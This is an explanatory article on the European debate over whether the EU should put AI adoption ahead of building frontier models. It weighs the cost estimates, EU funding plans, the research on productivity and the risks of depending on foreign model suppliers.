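# Diffusion over frontier: the argument that Europe should put AI adoption before building frontier models

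## Europe's position in AI and the policy choice it faces

"Diffusion over frontier" is the argument that the European Union will gain more by putting its money and political effort into spreading artificial intelligence (AI) quickly through its firms, hospitals and public offices than by competing to build frontier models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Proponents argue that productivity gains come from using AI, and that a machine-tool maker in Stuttgart can get them as readily from an American model as from a European one.

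Analysts at European think tanks have argued since at least 2023 that Europe should put AI adoption before building frontier models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, now uses much of their language, but it also pays for computing centres to train new models. Judging the argument requires knowing what the AI industry consists of and how little of it is European.

### The layers of the industry

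Chips, above all the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs, are the bottom layer of the AI industry. Data centres house these chips by the thousand and supply them with power and cooling. Developers use the resulting capacity, known as "compute", to make models. These models in turn support applications, such as a coding assistant, a program that drafts contracts or a system that inspects welds on a production line.

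Building a model, running it and applying it are different activities with very different costs. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips before the product earns anything. Running the finished model to answer users' requests, which engineers call inference, costs little per answer, but the total cost grows with use, and somebody has to own or rent the chips for as long as people use the model. A country with its own data centres can run a model it did not train if the developer has published the trained parameters (an open-weight model) or agrees to host the model there.

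Applying a model means fitting it into actual work. *How Europe can make the most of AI* (Meyers and Springford, 2023), a Centre for European Reform paper, charts the chain from developers through deployers to end users. Developers bring together datasets, computing power and coding expertise. Deployers adapt or combine the developers' systems, perhaps training them further on their own data, and use them in a particular setting, often without seeing the underlying code. In *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier* (2024), a policy brief for the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, Bertin Martens emphasised what he called derived models, which are smaller or specialised products built on an existing general model. For example, a company can make one by loading its own logistics records into ChatGPT for internal use, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original model.

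### Where Europe stands in each layer

Europe's strongest position in AI is in chipmaking equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that factories use to print the most advanced chips. But Europe designs and manufactures few of those chips.

Europe has under 5% of the world's AI computing power, as the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), and most of the rest is in the United States. Public machines add little to this capacity. EuroHPC, the EU's network of supercomputers, was designed for scientific research, and Martens noted for Bruegel in 2024 that it had no more than a few thousand Nvidia GPUs. A single Meta data centre reportedly had 600,000. American firms also dominate the European market for cloud services, through which most companies rent computing power.

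Mistral, based in Paris, is the best-known European developer of general-purpose models, but Europe has nothing to match ChatGPT or Gemini. In 2023, Meyers and Springford cited a count in which American developers accounted for 73% of the large AI models then in development and Chinese developers for 15%. Investors put more than $35 billion into AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024, of which the EU attracted 6%, according to Bruegel.

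In 2021, 8% of EU enterprises used AI in any form. By October 2025, the European Commission was quoting 13.5% for all businesses and 12.6% for small and medium-sized ones. Those figures were already somewhat old, and the share has very probably risen since. They are hard to compare with American figures because the US Census Bureau surveys employers of every size, while Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers. Historically, though, European companies have taken up new technology about 10 to 15 years later than American ones, according to the estimate that Meyers and Springford used.

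Advocates of diffusion think Europe can manage with a weak position in models, so most of these figures do not weaken their case. The exception is the rate of AI use. If European firms are slow to adopt technology in general, and have been for decades, advocates need to explain why AI will be different.

### How the argument developed

Meyers and Springford's paper of September 2023 is an early and fairly complete statement of this argument. They wrote that the American origin of most models was "not relevant from the perspective of European productivity", and they offered two historical cases. Britain does excellent basic research, but its productivity has stagnated for years because British businesses have not invested in existing technology. In the late nineteenth century, the United States concentrated on bringing European inventions into American industry, and grew fast.

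The paper attached conditions to its thesis that people tend to omit when they repeat it. Model developers had to compete vigorously, or one or two of them would keep most of the surplus. Reliance on foreign suppliers was tolerable as long as they were not too concentrated in one country, especially a geopolitical rival. In 2023 the paper could cite a long list of models from several regions, many of them open. It also described the technology as "currently no more than an advanced form of autocomplete", and anyone who sees AI that way will not worry much about who controls it. Models have become much more capable by late 2026, which raises the question of how much of the argument still holds.

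Martens made the economic case thirteen months later. He argued that the EU should not try to "play the US at its own game" and could thrive with smaller models that help firms offer AI-driven services, partly because it lacked the cloud companies, private finance and sales outlets that a frontier developer depends on. Similar essays followed in 2025, and Bruegel restated the position in February 2026.

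### What the EU has funded and proposed

Official policy has never chosen between using AI and building it. In his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, blamed weak productivity growth on too little investment in digital technology and too little use of it. Advocates of diffusion share that diagnosis, but his recommendations, which had no budget behind them, leaned towards building AI. According to Martens's summary for Bruegel, they included €100 billion for AI infrastructure, an AI incubator modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, European general-purpose and sectoral models, and mergers among Europe's cloud providers.

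The European Commission published its *AI Continent Action Plan* in April 2025, declaring the EU "committed and determined to become a global leader in Artificial Intelligence". The Commission hoped to mobilise up to €200 billion in total, as the German technology site heise online reported in *EU Commission*, and to triple data-centre capacity for AI within five to seven years. The plan's centrepiece was a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", very large computing sites. Capacity Media's *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU* described the fund as a public-private facility run with the European Investment Bank. The sites were meant to develop the next generation of AI models, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push*. The plan was therefore mainly about building models, although large data centres can also run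 models built by others.

Six months later, the Commission turned to AI adoption. On 8 October, the European Commission's *Commission launches two strategies to speed up AI uptake in European industry* (2025) presented the Apply AI Strategy, which aims to bring AI into key industries and the public sector with about €1 billion in support. In her *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called European companies the world leaders in industrial automation, which she described as "a critical foundation for industrial AI". Of all the EU's initiatives, this one comes closest to what Martens, Meyers and Springford had asked for.

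Apply AI also has much less funding than the gigafactories. When the Commission opened its call for gigafactories in July 2026, the planned number had grown to as many as seven, with up to €10 billion of public money meant to attract at least €20 billion from private investors, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). That public money is up to ten times the €1 billion for Apply AI, even though the speeches emphasise adoption more. The comparison is rough, because adoption also depends on rules and skills, and some of the compute will serve adopters.

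The technology sovereignty package of 3 June 2026 aimed instead at European control. For critical public contracts, companies would have to ensure that software and hardware are made in the EU, according to The National's *Making our own choices* (2026). Virkkunen described such contracts as a small part of the total, in fields like defence, but within those fields the rule could slow adoption wherever the best product is foreign. Public funding was a start, but the Commission said in the *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen* that "taxpayers cannot foot this bill alone", and it opened talks with member states and financiers about a large European equity fund. In November it proposed one, the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, as part of its Quantum Act, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

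On the same day in June, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish executive who has chaired Siemens, as special envoy for industrial AI. The post is unpaid and runs to 31 March 2027. *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* records that he suspended his seats on the advisory board of Google Cloud and on the board of C3.ai, an American AI software company, for the duration of the post. He was due to report in March 2027, but he said AI was moving too fast to wait until then, and on 30 November 2026 he gave Commission President Ursula von der Leyen a "blueprint" with first recommendations.

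Snabe's diagnosis resembles the argument for diffusion. He concluded that Europe is "far behind" the United States and China in developing AI but can still benefit greatly from applying it, if it finds momentum within 12 to 18 months. Von der Leyen conceded at the press conference that Europe was "perhaps" behind in building the most advanced models but said it was very well placed to use them, B.T. reported. Two weeks earlier, at a summit in Dublin, she had made a related case for using data from Europe's manufacturers, according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026).

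The recommendations cover both aims. Six of Snabe's ten initiatives concern sectors for using AI: health, transport, advanced manufacturing, agriculture and food, defence and space, and robotics. The other four concern the underlying technology: models, governance, compute and semiconductors. In these four areas, he wants a European chip design house, European language and industry models, and an increase in Europe's share of world AI compute to 15% by 2030.

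That last target is much more demanding than it looks, because Europe's share can triple only if its capacity grows by three times the factor that the world's does. If world capacity quadruples by 2030, Europe would need at least twelve times what it has today. The 2025 plan's goal of tripling capacity over five to seven years would then have left Europe with a smaller share than it started with.

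None of the blueprint is binding. Public comment closes on 22 January 2027, according to The News International, and CDE Almería's *La presidenta von der Leyen recibe el plan maestro* (2026) reports that von der Leyen has promised to take stock in March 2027.

### Three positions

Advocates of putting adoption first would devote additional money and ministerial time to getting existing models into use. They would buy or license the best models, whoever makes them, and manage the risk of dependence through competition between suppliers.

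A second camp wants Europe to have enough compute and bargaining power to obtain guaranteed access, meaning an assurance, backed by contract, law or leverage, that no foreign company or government will cut it off from frontier models. Its members mostly do not ask for a European frontier laboratory. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* calls for "leverage, not autarky". In September 2026 a group of experts convened by the economist Monika Schnitzer, with Daniel Privitera as editorial lead, published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). Its contributors include the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager. It sets a target of 15% of world compute by 2030, which Snabe later adopted, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*. The group warns that the wealth and strategic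 leverage from powerful AI "will, by default, concentrate outside of Europe". The strategy does not address how best to support adoption, so much of what it recommends is compatible with adopting first. The disagreement is over whether adoption is safe without the compute.

Others want Europe to build the capability itself. Some German firms were already asking for this in 2023, when the president of the German AI Association warned, in a passage that Meyers and Springford quote, that without its own basic technology German industry would "lose parts of the value chain". Draghi's CERN-like incubator takes this approach, as does the item on models in Snabe's blueprint, which calls for "globally competitive capabilities". Advocates of building have yet to agree on how close to the frontier a European model would have to come to count as competitive.

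## The economic case for adopting first

The case for putting adoption first has four premises. Building frontier models would cost Europe more than it could earn back. A lead in building models fades quickly, so customers can always buy a model close to the best. Most productive uses don't need the best model. In earlier technological revolutions, the countries that gained most were those that applied inventions widely, wherever the inventions came from. Proponents emphasize different premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

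### What building would cost

Martens made the cost argument most fully in his 2024 brief for Bruegel. Nvidia's AI chips then cost more than $30,000 each, so the 600,000 he attributed to Meta's most advanced centre came to $18 billion, before any other hardware. That was more than twice the EuroHPC budget for 2021 to 2027. He then multiplied this cost by nine, the number of EuroHPC supercomputers, and assumed the chips would be obsolete within a year, to get $162 billion a year. The $162 billion figure is too high, because nobody had proposed nine centres of Meta's size and older chips can still run models after better ones arrive.

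His training costs were also extrapolations. The cost of training a leading model grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year from 2016 to 2023, and at that rate a single model would cost $60 billion to train by 2030. The computing infrastructure behind GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, may have cost $800 million, which would grow to about $500 billion by 2030 at the same rate. If he had assumed that costs double each year, the infrastructure figure would have been about $100 billion.

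Later estimates vary widely, partly because they cover different things. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* asked for €30–35 billion over three years to give a public research institution competitive compute. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* concentrates on access to foreign models because a successful European project would be so expensive. The Czech writer Miloslav Nič (2026), in *Evropa a špičková AI*, reports the strategy's estimate as roughly €800 billion for the first three years of a serious attempt to catch up, but does not explain its basis. Schnitzer, who convened the strategy's expert group, has also spoken of €1.3 trillion, according to medianet's *Experten legen Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb vor* (2026), but that would pay for 45 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by 2030, far more than one laboratory needs. According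 to dpa-AFX's *Von der Leyen* (2026), von der Leyen said in November 2026 that €500 billion was needed for purposes including more computing power and European frontier models.

The European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture to work on frontier models, will start in the second quarter of 2027 with just over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That is about one eight-hundredth of the group's estimate, and the group thought a half-hearted attempt was probably the worst option, according to Nič.

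Martens argued that a European developer would lack customers even if its chips were paid for. Microsoft can put AI into its office software, Google into search and Meta into advertising. A European start-up that trained its model on a public supercomputer would have no comparable outlet, and would probably take the model to those same American companies. Martens allowed that public funds might replace the missing private equity, but argued that they could not create sales outlets, or the software and platform services that tie customers to a large cloud provider. Gaia-X, an EU-sponsored attempt at a European alternative to the American clouds, had attracted few users. The think tank interface has similarly criticised the gigafactories, arguing that the Commission seems to treat a shortage of compute as the main reason for Europe's lag and overlooks other causes.

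Part of this argument is weaker than it was in 2024, when Martens could point out that even OpenAI struggled to earn enough. Nič reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has risen from $4 billion to $100 billion in two years. Neither company began with an office suite or a search engine, so a developer with a good enough model can evidently find customers without one. But American investors and cloud partners backed both companies, and Europe still has few equivalents. European model developers earn less than 2% of what those two companies do.

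### The break-even sum

In an endnote, Martens calculated how large an economy has to be to pay for frontier AI. If digital firms make up 10% of GDP and invest €1 trillion a year in models, and this raises productivity by 3% in the other 90% of the economy, GDP rises by 0.9 × 3%, or 2.7%. If the investors keep half of the gain, they earn 1.35% of GDP. To recover their investment, they need a GDP of €1 trillion ÷ 0.0135, or about €74 trillion (Martens gives €72 trillion). No single economy is that large, and Martens concluded that the investment needs the combined market of the EU, the United States and the other advanced economies.

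The EU's GDP is about €18.5 trillion, which by the same formula would support investment of about €250 billion a year. The €800 billion estimate works out at €267 billion a year. On Martens's assumptions, then, an all-out European attempt would nearly pay for itself, even though the calculation was meant to show that Europe cannot afford to go it alone. That would require European developers to take the entire European market from their American rivals. With a quarter of that market, they would recover little more than €60 billion a year.

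Martens simply assumed that investors keep half the gain. If competition cut their share to a tenth, the European market would support only €50 billion a year, and recovering €1 trillion would take a GDP of €370 trillion, several times the world's. So the cost argument depends heavily on how much developers compete. The more they compete, the less any of them can recover by building a model, and the more of the gain users keep.

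Martens also compared one year's spending with one year's gain, although productivity gains usually last. A factory that has reorganised its maintenance around AI will not go back to the old way the following year. If each year's investment brought a gain that lasted five years, recouping €1 trillion would require a GDP of only about €15 trillion, less than the EU's. Counting a single year makes sense only if developers must spend the money again every year to keep earning, and Martens did cite an estimate that AI hardware loses its full value in eight and a half months. His approach may be nearly right for developers, since customers stop paying for a model once somebody offers a better one, but it is probably too pessimistic for society as a whole.

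The calculation is so sensitive to its assumptions that it is weak evidence for either side. A simpler and stronger argument for adoption is that European users can get their half of the gain from American models without anyone in Europe spending €800 billion first. Building its own models would give Europe a chance at the investors' half, plus independence. Martens accepted that independence has a value, and called the subsidy "the price for geopolitical independence".

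### How long a lead lasts

Europe loses little by not owning today's best model if that model will be ordinary next year. Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) calls AI development "a race nobody can dominate for long" and gives two reasons. First, computing efficiency improves exponentially, so a follower can match an earlier model with much less hardware. Second, developers cannot stop rivals from learning from their products through distillation, in which engineers ask a strong model many questions and train a cheaper one on its answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did this with OpenAI's models before its success in early 2025.

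In July 2025, *The smart second mover*, by the economist Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo, argued that if intelligence becomes a commodity, the model makers will not keep the economic value. Several companies were making similar models, and the cost per token (the small unit of text in which developers price their models) was falling sharply. The value may instead go to hardware companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, or to the firms that use AI most effectively in their own work. Investing in models or compute would then be a large bet on just two of many possible futures.

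The record since then is mixed. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by some months. This is good evidence that a given level of capability does not stay exclusive for long, and a European company with suitable hardware can run such a model without an American supplier's permission. But customers have not treated models as interchangeable. According to Nič, the market pays a hundred times more for access to American frontier models than for a European "fast follower". Some of that difference must come from sales forces, reputation and available computing power, and high revenue does not imply high profit. Even so, the difference is hard to explain if a model a few months behind is nearly as good for most buyers.

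A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. If the pace doubles, a six-month lag leaves a follower as far behind as a one-year lag did before. If better models speed up the development of their successors, the leader gains an advantage that distillation does not easily remove, because a rival can copy a model's answers only after its developer has released it.

The argument assumes both that leads in AI are short-lived and that building frontier models costs too much. These premises are in tension, because if distillation and efficiency gains let anyone catch up cheaply, Europe could too. Both can be true only if leading is expensive and following a few months behind is not. Europe could then afford to build a follower's model, but it would gain little economically because Chinese developers already give such models away.

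Adopters need several suppliers good enough to compete for their business, even if some leads last a long time. At present Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models near the frontier. Garicano and Saa-Requejo made their argument conditional on models becoming a commodity. If one company automated its own research and left the others far behind, its customers would have no comparable alternative, and the conclusion that Europe should put adoption first would no longer follow.

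### How much the best models are worth

Martens expected most productivity growth to take place below the frontier, because businesses take years to absorb a new technology. He expected much of it to come from derived models. A developer can make one by training an existing model a little further on examples from a single trade, so that it learns the trade's vocabulary and usual answers. Or the developer can leave the model unchanged and connect it to a company's records, so that a program finds the documents relevant to each question and gives them to the model with the question. Martens thought this second method would become widely used in industry. Neither method requires a huge training run, and competition is already intense. Martens wrote that by 2024 developers were releasing more than a dozen derived models an hour. He saw no market failure there that would justify a subsidy.

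Bruegel made the same argument in 2026 and recommended adapting models to small datasets from the businesses that will use them. The German researchers Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) also thought Europe had its best chance of catching up in specific applications. Their paper, *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, comments on a German government agreement with Nvidia, which they considered sensible but no substitute for European control of hardware and software.

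Some derived models still depend on frontier models, though. A maintenance assistant built on a small open-weight model does not. One built on OpenAI's newest model is cheap to make, but it uses a frontier model to answer every question, and its quality depends on that model. So although the low cost of derived models shows that Europe need not train frontier models, European firms may still need to use them.

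Specialists disagree about how much adopters would lose by doing without frontier models. The experts consulted for the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) regarded models behind the frontier as an imperfect substitute. One reason is that small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result, it will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. This difference hardly matters for sorting invoices, since each invoice is a separate short task, but it can determine whether an agent that spends a day rewriting a company's software is usable.

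In Europe 2031, a scenario of how AI could develop over the next few years, the most advanced models generate unprecedented economic value and there is no cheap or clever shortcut to building them, according to Frederike's summary in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*. Frederike objects that the scenario rests on a chain of uncertain assumptions. The scenario's companion page, *Compute Forecast*, points out that deploying AI at scale takes compute too, and advocates of adoption should accept this.

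Martens is probably still right about the number of uses, since most of what a firm does with AI is short and routine. But a few demanding uses in research, engineering and software may account for much of the value, and European industry competes in those areas.

### Whether history favours good adopters

Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare Europe today with America or Germany in the nineteenth century, when Britain led in technology. Europe has a large but only partly unified market, an educated workforce, and strong machinery, pharmaceutical and car industries that could use AI.

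The political scientist Jeffrey Ding turns this kind of comparison into a theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies raise productivity only as they spread through many industries, which takes decades, so the advantage goes to the country that spreads them most widely. He criticises the older view that a country rises by dominating new, fast-growing industries and taking the profits while its lead lasts. In his account, success with general-purpose technologies depends most on a broad supply of people with ordinary engineering skills, and on the schools, training and technical standards that produce them, and less on a handful of brilliant laboratories.

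Ding's main example is the period from 1870 to 1914. Germany had outstanding chemists and dominated synthetic dyes, one of the most advanced industries of the time. But the United States became the leading economy, which Ding credits to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and engineers agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, so factories could easily adopt each other's methods.

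But the United States also made its own machine tools. The example shows that wide use mattered more than leadership in a glamorous industry, but it doesn't settle whether a country can prosper while importing the key technology. Factories also owned the lathes they bought, whereas a factory that rents a model over the internet depends on the supplier every day. The comparison therefore works better for open-weight models than for the closed ones that lead the market.

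Ding's theory favours countries that are good at spreading technology. European firms have long been slower to adopt it than American ones, so the theory is no guarantee for Europe either. If Ding is right, European governments should worry more about that delay than about the lack of a European ChatGPT.

### What the advocates would do

These authors all want public policy to shift from building models to using them, but they disagree about regulation. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want much less of it for firms that use AI. They would remove the parts of the EU's AI Act that govern manufacturing and health care, and they suggest dropping the limits on fully automated decisions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Authorities would step in after harm occurs instead of approving products beforehand, and rules would lapse unless someone could demonstrate harm.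 Garicano and Saa-Requejo would also subsidise adoption aggressively through the tax system and pool anonymised data from factories and hospitals to give European firms training data that no single company could assemble.

Bruegel's 2026 text, by contrast, calls on the EU to "enforce more and better", possibly by moving digital enforcement from the Commission to an independent body. It opposes "buy European" rules and warns that the Commission's plan to relax limits on the use of sensitive data for training could weaken people's rights. It would limit public investment in compute to what is needed to keep the economy viable if foreign supply were disrupted. Its reasoning is that a company's nationality matters less than the law it obeys, since a European developer can build a biased model as easily as an American one.

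Martens, writing for the same think tank in 2024, took a position closer to Garicano's. He wanted the AI Act applied with "a razor-sharp focus on pro-innovation" guidance, and wanted competition authorities to let start-ups collaborate or even merge with large American technology companies, provided the contracts did not shut out rivals.

The two sides are closer on how to regulate the companies that supply the models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo would impose new obligations on these companies so that customers could switch easily, and Bruegel also wants firm rules to keep the market open. The main disagreement is over the rules for organisations that use the models, such as hospitals and manufacturers. Martens cited several studies in which the GDPR reduced investment in online consumer services, and described how Meta held back its most advanced models in Europe at the request of the Irish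 data protection regulator. The case for deregulating adoption depends on the claim that regulation keeps mid-sized manufacturers from using AI, and this evidence is weaker support for that claim because it is about consumer services and the data Meta could use to train its models.

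## Whether adoption raises productivity and who keeps the gains

Loosening the rules for hospitals and manufacturers that use AI makes sense only if AI makes them more productive, and national statistics are slow to show whether it does. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains the delay. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to clean its data, retrain its staff and reorganise its work. Statisticians count the hours this takes as an input, but they mostly do not count the resulting improvement in the firm's organisation as output.

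Suppose 100 workers produce €10 million a year, or €100,000 each. If five of them spend a year preparing the firm for AI, output falls to €9.5 million, and measured productivity falls to €95,000 per worker. If the whole staff then produces €10.8 million with the new methods, productivity rises to €108,000. On a graph, productivity traces a J, dipping before it climbs. This makes the case for adoption hard to test, because flat productivity can mean either that firms are busy reorganising or that they are getting nothing out of AI.

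### What adoption is worth

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues matched survey answers to the accounts of more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. Well-run firms are more likely to adopt AI, so simply comparing users with non-users would overstate its effect. The economists therefore predicted European firms' adoption from the adoption rates of similar American firms, which don't depend on how well the European firms are managed. They found that AI raised labour productivity by 4%, with no fall in employment. The gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms, and were bigger where firms also spent on software, data and training. The method fails if AI use in America affects European firms in some other way, for instance by making their American competitors stronger.

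*How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), estimated that AI adoption would raise Europe's productivity by about 1.1% in total over five years. The estimate combines each sector and occupation's exposure to AI, the wages a firm could save by adopting it, and the average productivity gain in each occupation. The estimated gains are larger in rich countries because they have more office work and higher wages. Norway could gain as much as 5% in the most optimistic case, and Romania just under 2%. The two studies are roughly consistent, since if firms producing a quarter of Europe's output adopted AI and each gained 4%, the total would rise by 1%.

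The IMF figure covers a one-off gain from doing existing work with AI. It leaves out new industries and faster research, which Misch and colleagues think could add about 1% a year to American productivity growth and somewhat less to Europe's. It also dates from November 2025, and models have improved a good deal since.

In *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy* (Encompass, October 2026), Jonathan Dupont and Rafi Pollack-Joyce estimate much larger gains. By their modelling, fast adoption would be worth €1.2 trillion a year to the EU by 2030, and slow adoption €0.7 trillion. They also think Europe already gains about €0.2 trillion a year from AI, which is about 1% of GDP and nearly as much as the IMF expected over five years. The article does not explain how they reached these totals, so the IMF's figure is safer to plan with, even if it proves too low.

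The effects of AI adoption also depend on what other countries do. In *AI and Trade* (May 2026), Muhammed Yıldırım of Harvard's Growth Lab modelled this, starting from experiments in which AI raised productivity by 14% to 55% on the tasks it suits. He scaled these gains by the share of such tasks in each sector and by each country's likely rate of adoption, then put the results into a model of world trade. Since nobody knows how fast AI will spread, he assumed it would follow either electricity (slow) or computers and the internet (medium).

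In this model, foreign progress makes imports cheaper for every country that trades, but countries that adopt AI more slowly than their competitors lose customers. Suppose American engineering consultancies use AI to cut their prices by a tenth. A Spanish builder that hires them gains without using AI itself, but a Spanish consultancy that has not adopted AI loses customers or has to cut its own prices. Yıldırım concludes that Europe "cannot free-ride its way to growth", because cheaper imports do not make up for the lost competitiveness.

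If the EU adopts AI as fast as its trading partners, its share of world income stays about the same over ten years. If it lags, the share falls by 2.5% to 4.1%. Taken literally, these figures would reduce a 17% share to between 16.3% and 16.6%, a real but modest loss. The effects vary widely between countries. Ireland gains more than the United States in the medium scenario, and almost as much from foreign adoption as from its own, because its economy is so open. France gains little from foreign adoption. Bulgaria, Romania, Croatia and Cyprus stay below the world average.

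Yıldırım finds the largest gains in information technology, finance and professional services, while the Commission and its envoy Snabe talk mostly about factories. Yıldırım's estimates concern generative AI, which mainly helps with office work, and better robots could increase the gains in manufacturing. Still, on present evidence, a European adoption policy that concentrated on manufacturing would miss much of the benefit.

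### Why European firms adopt slowly

European firms have a poor record with earlier technology. According to van Ark's *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework* (2026), a paper for the Productivity Institute in Manchester, output per hour worked at constant prices rose from $88 to $102 in the United States between 2018 and 2025, but only from $79 to $81 in the euro area. The gap grew from $9 to $21. France, Germany and the Netherlands were slightly ahead of the United States in 2018 but $8 to $13 behind by 2025.

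In February 2026, Bruegel said the United States had not yet turned AI adoption into productivity gains. That claim is now doubtful, though nobody has refuted it. Van Ark's figures show American productivity growing by about 2% a year over the period, and he thinks AI may recently have sped up growth among the world's most productive firms. But the American lead was already opening before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and national totals cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes.

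Draghi blamed much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States on its small technology sector. Dupont and Pollack-Joyce calculate that 13 American technology giants account for only about a fifth of the gap, and van Ark finds that productivity has grown slowly within most European industries, so a bad mix of industries cannot be the main cause. Both findings support the case for diffusion, though they somewhat understate the giants' importance, because software from Microsoft or Google also makes its customers more productive. Van Ark wants Europe to strengthen both frontier development and diffusion, but regards weak diffusion as the bigger constraint.

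His main explanation is that European firms invest too little in intangible assets such as software, data, training and good management. These investments produce the dip in the J-curve, so an economy that makes few of them has barely started down the curve, let alone reached the bottom. The data behind this part of his argument end in 2021, before generative AI, but Aldasoro and Gambacorta's finding that training and data increase the gains from AI is consistent with it. Finance is part of the problem, because a bank can't repossess a workforce's training the way it can repossess a machine. Misch and colleagues therefore want deeper European capital markets and accounting rules that give intangible assets more weight.

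The IMF economists also blame national barriers inside the single market. A company that sells scheduling software to Dutch clinics may face different standards in Italy, so it has fewer customers over whom to spread its costs, and Italian clinics get a worse or more expensive product. Workers find it hard to move to growing firms when another country does not recognise their degrees or they cannot take their pensions with them. These explanations are plausible, but they apply to nearly every technology, and the economists do not measure how much each one slows AI. They also list expensive electricity, but that matters more for running data centres than for using a model over the internet.

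Many companies complain about regulation, but evidence of its effects is more limited. Siemens and SAP have lobbied for changes to the EU's AI and data rules, and Euronews (2026) reported in April that Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he supported simplification. Both companies know their business, but they also have an interest in lighter rules. Yıldırım thinks Europe's slower adoption partly reflects deliberate choices about safety and privacy, but he leaves open whether the benefits of those choices outweigh the drawbacks.

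According to Dupont and Pollack-Joyce, a larger share of working-age adults uses generative AI in the EU than in the United States, and the median member state ranks 27th in the world for ChatGPT messages per person, while the United States ranks 51st. This is the best evidence that AI may spread differently from cloud computing or e-commerce, where Europe lagged, but it does not show that firms have reorganised. An accountant who drafts letters with ChatGPT saves a few minutes, but her firm's productivity may hardly change until the firm changes how it prepares accounts.

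### How a supplier can keep the gain

Yıldırım's breakdown of the gains has no separate item for what adopters pay model owners. That payment depends on the adopter's next-best option. Suppose the best model saves a factory €1 million a year, while an open-weight model would save it €800,000 and cost €50,000 to run. The open model would save the factory €750,000 after running costs, so the best model's supplier can charge at most €250,000. Without the open model, the supplier could charge nearly €1 million.

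Switching costs raise the price further. If leaving the supplier would cost the factory €200,000 in retraining and testing, the supplier can charge almost €450,000 before leaving would save the factory money within the year. The supplier may also learn from its customers' data how their businesses work, then sell that knowledge to their competitors or enter their market itself. American companies have a head start because they already supply much of the software that European firms use. According to figures Euronews (2026) reported in May, they had 80% of Europe's cloud market, 59% of its enterprise software revenue and 73% of its market for customer management software.

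Garicano and Saa-Requejo favour adoption but take seriously the danger that other companies will capture the gains. They point to Europe's telecoms companies, which built the mobile networks and became "dumb pipes" for American services, and to its hotels, which they say pay up to 30% of a booking to a single platform. They cite Spotify and SAP as successes because both grew into global companies without owning the operating systems on people's phones.

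The successes of SAP and Spotify are less reassuring than they look. SAP was selling business software decades before smartphones existed, and its customers find it notoriously hard to leave. Spotify spent years fighting Apple over the terms of its app store, until the European Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion in 2024. Garicano and Saa-Requejo conclude that European firms should gather data nobody else has and integrate AI so deeply that their customers would find it hard to switch. So they want switching to be easy when European firms buy AI and hard when they sell products built with it. That is sensible for each firm, but it moves the lock-in further down the chain, and the customers locked in may be other European firms.

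A reader of Silicon Continent, the newsletter that published the essay, responded to the hotel case by saying that booking platforms had brought small hotels online and helped them fill their rooms. He cited research suggesting that accommodation was the only European sector with productivity gains within firms. Garicano agreed that the platforms raised productivity, but said that Booking.com's market power let it keep much of the surplus, and that a hundred competing platforms would leave more of it with the hotels. The reader answered that smaller regional platforms, some of them state-run, charge no less, and that the average commission is closer to 15%. Garicano said he did not know those data.

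If the reader is right about the smaller platforms, the commission may mostly reflect the cost and value of finding guests. Either way, the hotels gained from adopting, and a hotel that stayed offline to avoid the commission would probably have done worse. The argument was about how much of €100 they should have to pay in commission.

### Making suppliers replaceable

The first essay's remedy is to make it easy for customers to switch suppliers. Developers selling models in Europe would have to offer a standard programming interface for customers' software to send requests and receive answers. Customers could take with them the data they had used to adapt a model, and suppliers could not demand exclusivity. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare this to the EU's payment services rules, which forced banks to open their systems to new financial companies.

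A common interface removes one obstacle to switching but leaves others. A hospital that moves its records to another model still has to adapt that model and check that it does not make new mistakes. Another reader objected that a company with a new kind of product might not offer it in Europe. A mandatory standard that lagged behind the technology would then slow the adoption it was meant to protect.

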